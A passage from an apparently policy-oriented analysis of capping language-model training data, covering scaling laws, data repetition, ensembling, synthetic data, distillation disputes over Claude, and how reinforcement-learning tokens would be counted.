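The main effect on makers of small models would therefore be higher running costs. The cost of generating a token rises roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters, so the 18-billion-parameter replacement would cost a little over twice as much to run, although training it would take less compute than training Llama 3 8B did. Customers who want cheap answers, or who run models on their own laptops and phones, would notice the difference. The makers of the largest models couldn't get back to the same loss however much they spent, which is what someone trying to slow the most advanced systems would want.

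Developers might reduce the extra running cost with models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The formula comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it doesn't show how much the extra parameters in these other models would make up for missing data.

### A cap that rises each year

A token cap could rise by 0.2 orders of magnitude (58 per cent) a year, the limit that Nardo (2023) proposed in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* for growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. That limit would let compute double every 18 months. At the time, compute was growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Under the target, nobody could have trained a model the size of GPT-4 until 2029. Nardo took the figure from a suggestion by Jaime Sevilla and meant it as a rallying point, like the 2°C climate target, for people who might disagree about both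 the reasons and the policy.

Because compute-optimal data grows only with the square root of compute, the matching limit on tokens would grow by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 26 per cent, a year and double every three years. A token cap that rose by 58 per cent a year would let the compute used in compute-optimal runs grow 2.5-fold a year, which is most of the way back to the pace that Nardo wanted to slow.

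Nardo's limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and reaches 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. At 20 tokens per parameter, these correspond to 1.8 trillion and 4.6 trillion tokens. The limit would not reach 15 trillion tokens until 2031 or 36 trillion until 2035, though developers had disclosed datasets of both sizes by 2025. Actual growth is much faster than the limit's. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year.

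The two limits are equivalent only if developers stick to the compute-optimal ratio. Under the compute limit, they could keep their models the same size and increase tokens by the full 58 per cent a year, and under the token limit they could keep adding parameters.

One part of Nardo's plan would help account for improvements in algorithms. If a new method cut the compute needed for a given test score to a tenth, a model that used it would count as having used ten times its actual compute. A token cap could use a similar multiplier, but someone would have to measure the gain from each new method, and developers could hide their methods to keep the multiplier low.

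### Where a cap would bind today

The table compares some of the largest datasets in Epoch AI's list, which runs to August 2025, with the compute-optimal number of tokens for the same compute.

| Model | Tokens used | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 trillion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth preview (Meta) | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 13 trillion |
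| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 16 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 15 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 trillion |

The last column is only a rough guide, since the 20-to-1 ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, and most models in the table don't. Even so, a cap of 14 trillion tokens would have forced every developer in the table to change its plans. Each could have avoided a higher loss by training a larger model on fewer tokens with the same compute, though that model would have cost more to run.

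A token cap might reduce performance only slightly even for a much larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that were pretraining, the compute-optimal dataset would be about 41 trillion tokens. A cap of 15 trillion would raise the loss by about 0.002 in the refit, or 0.013 with the original constants, if xAI were willing to build a model with 5.6 trillion active parameters. Loss changes slowly near the compute-optimal point, so a cap has to be well below that point to reduce performance much, which at today's scale means a few trillion tokens at most.

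A cap stops mattering once it exceeds the text that exists. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, calculated the figure Caputo cites, 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index and an average of about 7,000 bytes of text per page, which gave a raw total of around 510 trillion tokens. They then assumed that 10 to 40 per cent of this, after removing duplicates, is good enough to use, and scaled the result up because developers can train on the same text several times.

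The 300 trillion figure therefore counts some tokens more than once. For a cap on unique tokens, the better figure is the amount of filtered text before repetition, which on their numbers is between about 50 trillion and 200 trillion tokens. If Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens were all public web text, they would be between a fifth and seven tenths of that amount.

The estimate also counts existing text whether or not developers may lawfully use it, as BetaKit pointed out in *Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight* (2024). In the year to April 2024, website owners added AI-specific restrictions to 5 per cent of the data in three common web datasets, and to 25 per cent of the data from their most important sources. Villalobos and colleagues think that private messages and closed social media could bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, though using them would be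 a serious breach of privacy. Paying people to write more would hardly help, since ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Villalobos and colleagues expect developers who train compute-optimally to use up the stock of public human text at around 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it would increase that much in a little under three years. They put the most likely date at 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032, and earlier if developers overtrain heavily. A cap of 100 trillion tokens might only bring the shortage forward by a year or two, while a cap of 5 trillion would create one now.

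### From loss to abilities

These results all concern loss, whereas the worry is about what models can do, and small changes in loss can go with large changes in test scores. In the refit, cutting a 750-billion-parameter model's training data from 15 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion lowers the probability it gives to the correct next token (a geometric average) only from about 15.2 per cent to 14.6 per cent. The formula puts the loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla at 0.057 with the original constants and 0.026 in the refit, in each case less than the effect of the tenfold cut under the same constants. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 per cent and Chinchilla 67.6 per cent.

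Chinchilla improved in 51 of the subjects, stayed level in two and got worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues changed the training program as well as the balance of parameters and tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from a better program.

The effect of a change in loss also depends on the model's starting loss. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* fits an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores. As loss falls, scores hardly move at first, then rise quickly, then level off near the top. The same 0.042 increase in loss could therefore lower a model's score by many points on a test it has half mastered, but hardly at all on one that is very easy or very hard for it. Tasks with many steps are more sensitive to such changes. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish a five-step task 59 per cent of the time, but only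 33 per cent of the time if its accuracy per step drops to 80 per cent.

Caputo thinks that loss tracks useful abilities reasonably well overall, but notes that models sometimes gain abilities nobody predicted from their training. Because loss is an average over all tokens, it can change very little when a model gains such an ability. If a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, the model's average loss falls by 0.0004. That is a fifth of the smallest effect that the 15-trillion-token cap would have on a run the size of Grok 4.

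## Getting more from the same tokens

A developer under a cap on unique tokens can train on its text more than once. Until recently, most developers of large language models made only one pass, partly because nobody knew how much repetition helped. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. The model that made four passes over 44 billion unique tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the model that made a single pass over 178 billion.

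### What repetition is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula in which each pass is worth a little less than the one before:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. D′ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. The constant R*, estimated at 15.39, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With four passes, R is 3 and D′ is about 3.7 times U. As the number of passes grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ levels off at about 16.4 times U. The table applies the formula to a cap of 1.5 trillion unique tokens.

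| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | 3 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| 4 | 6 trillion | 5.6 trillion |
| 16 | 24 trillion | 15.9 trillion |
| 64 | 96 trillion | 24.2 trillion |
| Endless | No limit | 24.6 trillion |

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. If the formula holds that far, Meta could have made up for a tenfold cut in unique text, without a larger model, by making 14 or 15 passes over the remaining 1.5 trillion tokens. This would have taken about 45 per cent more training compute.

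The formula discounts extra parameters as well as repeated tokens, so it predicts smaller gains for the biggest models. Parameters beyond the compute-optimal size for a model's unique text lose value quickly, and even an unlimited number are worth at most 6.3 times the compute-optimal number. With both discounts, unlimited passes and unlimited model size can do no better than a compute-optimal run on just under ten times the data. A cap of 1.5 trillion unique tokens would thus limit performance to about that of a 750-billion-parameter model trained once on 15 trillion tokens, and reaching that limit would take infinite compute.

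### When repetition starts to hurt

Some models get worse with more passes, usually because they overfit, meaning that they memorise details of their training text and become worse at predicting new text. The formula cannot show this decline, and Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the runs where it happened out of the fit.

Repeated tokens are worth less in newer measurements, especially for large models. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured their value directly, by comparing training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text, instead of inferring it from a fitted law. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as fresh text. But four passes over the same 1 billion tokens were worth about 3.4 billion fresh tokens for a 59-million-parameter model and 2.8 billion for a 1-billion-parameter model. The best number of passes over a fixed dataset fell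 from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

They also estimated that the average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes for models that process up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Developers can therefore repeat text more often when training small, overtrained models than when training large ones. This would make a cap on unique tokens fairly easy to get around for small models, unlike a cap on tokens processed.

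How early repetition starts to hurt also depends on the training settings. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) add an overfitting penalty to the scaling formula. They find that strong weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero at each training step, cuts that penalty by about 70 per cent. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe, so a developer that tuned its settings could probably make more passes over its data than they suggest.

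### Using compute to save data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a developer could do with 200 million tokens and as much compute as it liked. Their baseline already allowed repeated passes and larger models. It eventually got worse on both counts, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then made three changes:

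- They raised weight decay to about 30 times its usual value for the largest models. Loss now kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the baseline.
- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Models trained from different random starting points make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. With 300-million-parameter models, the estimated limit was 3.27.
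- They combined larger models with larger ensembles, which brought the limit down to 3.17.

The baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to reach that last figure, hence the claim that these methods make data go five times further. But 3.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the baseline would with 3.75 times as much data. If that gain carried over to a cap of 1.5 trillion unique tokens, it would have the same effect as raising the cap to 5.6 trillion for a developer that already repeated its text.

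An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as one of them, but distillation removes most of the extra compute. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight had a loss of 3.32. Kim and colleagues sampled text from the ensemble, mixed it with the original data and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The new model had a loss of 3.36, which preserves 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over the single model.

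They also continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model, on 4 billion tokens of a 73-billion-token mathematics dataset. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a model trained on the whole dataset. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, which seems too high because the full-data model used the dataset's original training settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, and might have raised the full-data model's score too.

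Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that more compute can keep helping even when the data stays fixed. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and more compute raised the loss. Baron and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for each size of run, added ensembling, and reached a loss of 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

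### Contests with a fixed dataset

The research company Q Labs runs a contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, that works much like a cap on unique tokens. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss wins. In March 2026, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on the 100 million tokens, matched the performance a standard model would need 1 billion tokens to reach.

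Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, then found a way to build the ensemble with less compute. They saved a snapshot after every two passes of a long run, rather than training every member from scratch, and trained each new snapshot partly to match the previous one's predictions. With 256 passes in total, this raised the gain from about 10 times to about 12. Increasing the total to 960 passes raised it only to 12.9.

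By their figures, the ordinary ensemble that gave the tenfold gain used about 26 times as much compute as a single model of the same size would need for one pass over ten times the data. The ensemble made 256 passes in total, so it processed 25.6 billion tokens, while the single model would process 1 billion.

The BabyLM Challenge, an academic contest, lets entrants train on at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child has heard by early adolescence. People learn language from far fewer words than current models use, so there is no obvious reason to think today's methods are close to the limit of what can be learned from a given amount of text.

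### Changing how the model learns

Diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random during training, whereas ordinary models learn to predict the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model a new task each time. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that diffusion models are better when text is scarce, and compares the two kinds of model using the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues.

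A developer may be able to get some of the same benefit without switching. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) added a second task to ordinary training, in which the model predicts the next token while some of the earlier ones are hidden. This lowered loss further than strong weight decay alone in models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Strong weight decay also helped diffusion models substantially.

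Changes to the model's design can save data too. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, tested a design that adds the model's final internal result for one token to the input for the next. Training takes 20 to 27 per cent more compute per token. With 100 unique tokens per parameter and three passes over the data, a 271-million-parameter model needed 41 per cent less unique data to reach the same loss.

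The saving depends on having plenty of text relative to the model's size. With two passes, the design saved compute only above about 33 unique tokens per parameter. Below that, another pass was a better use of the compute. Under a cap of 1.5 trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model would have 188 unique tokens per parameter, well above that threshold. A 75-billion-parameter model would have 20, roughly the break-even point for three passes. Huang and colleagues also note that a developer free to choose its model size would do slightly better by spending the extra compute on a larger ordinary model. Like repetition, this method would therefore mostly help developers of small models.

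### Choosing and ordering the text

A token cap counts all tokens equally, so developers have a reason to fill their allowance with the most useful ones. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a common filter on 178 billion tokens of web text, keeping the quarter of the samples that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. Two passes over the remaining 44 billion tokens gave better results on a set of 19 language tasks than one pass over 84 billion unfiltered tokens, so each filtered token was worth roughly two ordinary ones or more. Removing passages that overlapped with others, which left 21 billion tokens for four passes, did not help.

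A developer under a real cap would have far more text to choose from. If between 50 trillion and 200 trillion tokens of usable public text exist, as the figures from Villalobos and colleagues imply, a developer capped at 1.5 trillion could keep only the best one token in 33 to one in 133. No experiment here shows how much such strict selection would help. It might also have a drawback, since a model trained only on text that resembles Wikipedia would learn less about how people talk, joke or write code. Still, a developer would drop the worst tokens first, so halving the number of tokens would remove much less than half of what a model could learn.

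The order in which a model sees repeated data also matters. Chai and Xiong varied only this order, keeping the number of parameters, unique tokens and passes the same. Some models went through the whole dataset before starting again, while others repeated one portion several times before moving to the next. The second method raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.3 in the units of the scaling formulas, or some 30 times the effect of cutting a model's data from 15 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. This is a worst case from small models, and a competent developer would avoid it. But a regulator who counted tokens would record the same figures for both methods.

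Chai and Xiong found other differences that a count would not show. Loss also rose when the repeats were concentrated in a smaller share of the samples, and more predictable text lost value faster when repeated. Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass helped only when there were many repeats.

### Do the gains hold at larger scale?

The evidence for repeating data a few times is the most likely to hold for large models. The largest dataset Muennighoff and colleagues tested had 178 billion unique tokens, so a cap of 1.5 trillion is only about eight times larger. Repeating data this way also takes relatively little compute. Four passes over 1.5 trillion tokens with a 300-billion-parameter model would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

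The fivefold and tenfold gains are much less certain. Kim and colleagues tested datasets from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves had similar slopes for all three recipes, which suggests that the gains would stay about the same as datasets grow, but they call this analysis preliminary. A cap of 1.5 trillion tokens is more than 900 times the size of their largest dataset. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* says its experiments, with up to 400 million unique tokens, are also small compared with those at the frontier.

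The experiments also used models that were unusually large for the amount of data. The Slowrun models have 18 parameters for every unique token. Across 257 published models, Huang and colleagues found that the median ordinary model with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter. Overfitting is a much smaller problem for such a model, so methods that prevent it help less. A tight cap would push developers towards larger models relative to their data, as in the experiments, but only if they could afford them.

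They could not get the tenfold gain soon. A Slowrun ensemble scaled up in proportion to a cap of 1.5 trillion tokens would have models of 27 trillion parameters and make 256 passes over the data. It would take about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 120 times the estimate for Grok 4. At the recent pace, training compute would take about three years to grow that much. Versions that use less compute would presumably bring smaller gains.

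People who follow such contests disagree about how much they matter to large companies. A commenter on *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months*, a forum post about a related contest for fast training, compared the contest to a hobbyist finding better ways to grow a common bacterium, and thought it unlikely to help well-funded companies much. But at least one method from that contest has been used in large models. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both listed in the last section's table.

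### Could a cap weaken itself?

A company that cannot use more text has a stronger reason to fund research into using text better. If the research succeeds, the same cap allows more capable models each year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* cites an estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 2.8 a year. If all of this progress acted like extra data, as most of it has so far, it would take a little over two years to undo a tenfold cut in training data.

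That is probably too fast, because the estimate describes a period when developers could also keep adding data, and some improvements need plenty of it. For example, the feedback design that Huang and colleagues tested saves nothing when unique text is scarce. But even half that rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, would undo the cut in four and a half years.

Supporters of a cap could reply that companies already have good reason to do this research. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while pretraining compute grows about fourfold. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that good code, mathematics, medical text and languages other than English are already in short supply. Researchers ran all the experiments in this section without a cap. Companies do already have this incentive, but a cap would surely strengthen it. A developer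 that now trains on 36 trillion tokens can put off solving a shortage that may be a few years away, but a cap of 1.5 trillion would make the shortage its most urgent problem.

Small experiments give little support to an argument that such research is slow, since Q Labs reported its tenfold gain within a few weeks of starting the contest. Large runs are harder to improve, because nobody can afford to try hundreds of settings on them. Kim and colleagues searched extensively for the best settings at each size. Baron and colleagues have made good settings easier to find, however, with formulas that predicted nearly the best settings for a run with 16 times the compute of their test runs.

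A better reason to expect a cap to keep some of its effect is that most of these methods, apart from choosing text more carefully, need more compute. They replace data with extra passes, extra models or larger models, and the compute needed rises steeply after the first few passes. A cap on unique tokens would therefore slow developers most while compute was scarce, and a separate limit on compute would make that effect last longer.

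A better training method, unlike a stock of unused text, can also spread to developers the cap doesn't cover. A company in a country with no limit could apply it to all the text it had. Once the cap ended, everyone else could do the same, and models might then improve faster than if the cap had never existed. Data-efficient methods would also help groups with little text, including anyone who wanted to train a model on a small collection of dangerous material.

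## Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning

A developer that has used up its allowance of human text could still train on text that its own models write, on answers from another company's model, or on a model's attempts to solve problems. Leading developers already do all three, and how much a cap would slow them depends on which of these tokens it counts.

### Text that models write

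The simplest kind of synthetic data is a paraphrase. A model rewrites an encyclopedia article, perhaps as a conversation or a list of questions and answers. The rewrite contains no new facts, but a model trained on several wordings of a fact is more likely to learn the fact and less likely to memorise a particular string of words.

In its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, compared training on ten passes over the original articles with training on one pass over each of ten rewrites. The model answered more factual questions correctly after training on the rewrites. Both methods process about the same number of tokens, so a cap on tokens processed would count them about equally. Under a cap on unique tokens, the rewrites would count as ten times as many tokens as the originals if the cap included synthetic text, and as the same number if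 it included only human text.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, of more than 1,000 models trained on different mixtures. Used alone, rewritten web text was no better than ordinary web text, and textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch were worse. But models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with ordinary text alone, at least on the larger datasets. If that gain held at a far larger scale than the study tested, a developer limited to processing 1.5 trillion tokens could do as well as one using 7.5 trillion to 15 trillion ordinary tokens.

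Developers can also have a model write new problems and answer them, then use a checker to throw out the bad answers. The checker can be a calculator for a question like "What is 37 × 48?" or a set of tests for the code in a programming exercise. Suppose a model gets 30 per cent of its answers right, and the checker accepts 99 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. About 89 per cent of the accepted answers will be right, so the developer can train on data much better than the model's usual output. The improvement comes from the checker, which is why this works best in mathematics and programming and much less well for history essays or business plans. A cap on human text would therefore leave developers freest to improve the skills most useful for AI research.

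Writing and checking synthetic data takes compute. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, according to an analysis that Epoch AI published with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. They call phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

### Model collapse

The best-known reason to doubt that synthetic data can replace human text is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about historic architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

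When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare words and facts disappear first. If "hedgehog" makes up one word in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from that sample will never write the word, and neither will any model that learns only from its output. Each generation of models loses a few more words and facts and adds its own mistakes.

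Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) changed one thing in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they proved that the error from noise then stays bounded. When each generation replaces the last, ten generations bring ten times the error of one. When the data accumulates, the tenth generation supplies only a tenth of the dataset, and its noise adds about a hundredth as much error as the first generation's. The total can never exceed

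1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation. They found the same pattern in small language models, whose loss rose when synthetic text replaced the original and stayed stable or fell when they added it.

Their version is closer to what developers do. Companies keep their human text and discard much of what their models write. Even in the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, keeping a tenth of the original data prevented most of the damage. However, a cap could push developers partway back towards replacing human text if synthetic tokens count towards the total, because each synthetic token added would take the place of a human one. A mixture with one third synthetic text still did well in the study by Kang and colleagues, but they tested only one generation, and collapse builds up over many generations.

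### Learning from another model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Where a human text continues "a hedgehog knows one big" with the single word "thing", a teacher can give a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 80 per cent for "thing" and 5 per cent for "secret", so the student learns much more from each token than it would from human text. An outside company can usually see the teacher's answers but not these probabilities. Even so, a good worked solution shows the student how to break a problem into steps.

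A capped developer could use distillation to obtain much of what an uncapped model has learned. The uncapped model, or teacher, may have needed trillions of tokens to learn which arguments hold up and which computer programs run, but the student can copy much of that from far fewer examples. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta used its Behemoth model, which trained on 30 trillion tokens, to teach the smaller Llama 4 models. If a cap of 1.5 trillion tokens now came into force, a developer could train a new student on 1.5 trillion tokens with Behemoth's probabilities attached and truthfully report only those 1.5 trillion.

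Distillation alone is better for catching up than for getting ahead, because a student model mostly learns capabilities its teacher already has. If a cap covered every developer, nobody could train a new teacher on unlimited data, and the existing ones would slowly fall out of date. Developers would get around the cap mostly by distilling from models trained before it began or in countries outside it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from.

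### The dispute over Claude

The best-documented distillation dispute of 2026 concerns Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said the companies wanted answers to train on and tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

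A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and named seven Chinese developers. It gave counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges. The daily averages below are those counts divided by the number of days covered.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
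| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These numbers don't show how much the models gained. Anthropic can count the requests it receives, but it has to infer who sent them and what the senders did with the answers. Some of the exchanges also had other uses. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of those exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its requests over one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected.

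Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and wants governments to act against them. But OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

The argument has been fiercest over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to build K3. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests distillation, but training on the many conversations with Claude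 that people have posted online could have the same effect. Other researchers thought there was no good evidence of distillation, according to Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Moonshot credits K3's gains to architectural changes, and the Chinese government has called such accusations groundless.

Those researchers spoke before Anthropic's September report, which makes it more likely that Moonshot trained on some of Claude's output. The report is much weaker evidence for the claim about Fable. Most of the Moonshot traffic it describes went to a different model, Opus, and it describes Zhipu, not Moonshot, as trying to target Fable before giving up.

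If the counts are roughly right, distillation takes up little of a token budget. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is less than 1 per cent of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. At 10,000 tokens each, they would be about 4 per cent. Alibaba could fit them under almost any cap by dropping some of its lowest-quality web pages.

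There is also some early evidence of what happens when distillation becomes harder. In November, unnamed sources told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model and had also slowed Moonshot. One of them said that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect the same month, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects the loss of distillation to affect post-training and smaller updates first, and the loss of compute to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

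### Which tokens count in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training data even harder to count, because the model writes most of it during training. In one training step, for example, the developer might give the model a 200-token mathematics problem, and the model might make 16 attempts of about 5,000 tokens each. A checker then compares each final answer with the correct one, giving 1 point to each of the 4 right attempts and 0 to the 12 wrong ones.

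In a common version of the method, the training program then compares each score with the group's average, here 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. A regulator could count this step in at least four ways.

| What the rule counts | Tokens |
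|---|---|
| The problem, as collected text | 200 |
| The successful attempts | 20,000 |
| All the attempts | 80,000 |
| All the attempts, with the problem repeated before each | 83,200 |

The usual definition of tokens processed supports using the last figure, since the model trains on its wrong attempts as well as its right ones. A cap on unique human text would count only the problem's 200 tokens, however often the developer reused it. Counting only successful attempts would leave out the failures, which the model also learns from. If all 16 attempts failed, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing, but a rule that included all attempts would still count 80,000 tokens.

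The choice matters a great deal at the largest scale. Generating a token adds about two operations per active parameter to the usual six for training on it. If a developer spent equal compute on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the attempts would add about three quarters as many tokens as pretraining used. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI suggested that it had spent about equal compute on each for that model. If pretraining took half of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a compute-optimal dataset would be about 29 trillion tokens, and the attempts would add roughly 22 trillion. By contrast, post-training made up less than 1 per cent of all tokens for the small open models.

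### How much a model can gain from few tasks

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single mathematics problem, which it attempted anew at every training step. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same as when it was trained on about 1,200 problems.

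The model can't have learned that much mathematics from one problem. Wang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from presenting answers in the right format, and that only 8.6 points went beyond this. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Spurious Rewards* that even random scores, unrelated to whether the answers were right, could help. A larger Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same test with random scores, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random scores did little for models from other families. The Qwen model apparently already had useful habits, such as working through a problem in code, and training made it use them more often.

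If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, a cap on pretraining data also limits what reinforcement learning can bring out. But a cap won't help much with models that have already finished pretraining, and limiting the number of reinforcement learning tasks would do little if one task can be enough to bring out those abilities.

Larger runs suggest that reinforcement learning can add a lot. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute,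 and thinks that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Laws based on the scale of pretraining miss much of this progress, as Caputo warned early in 2025.

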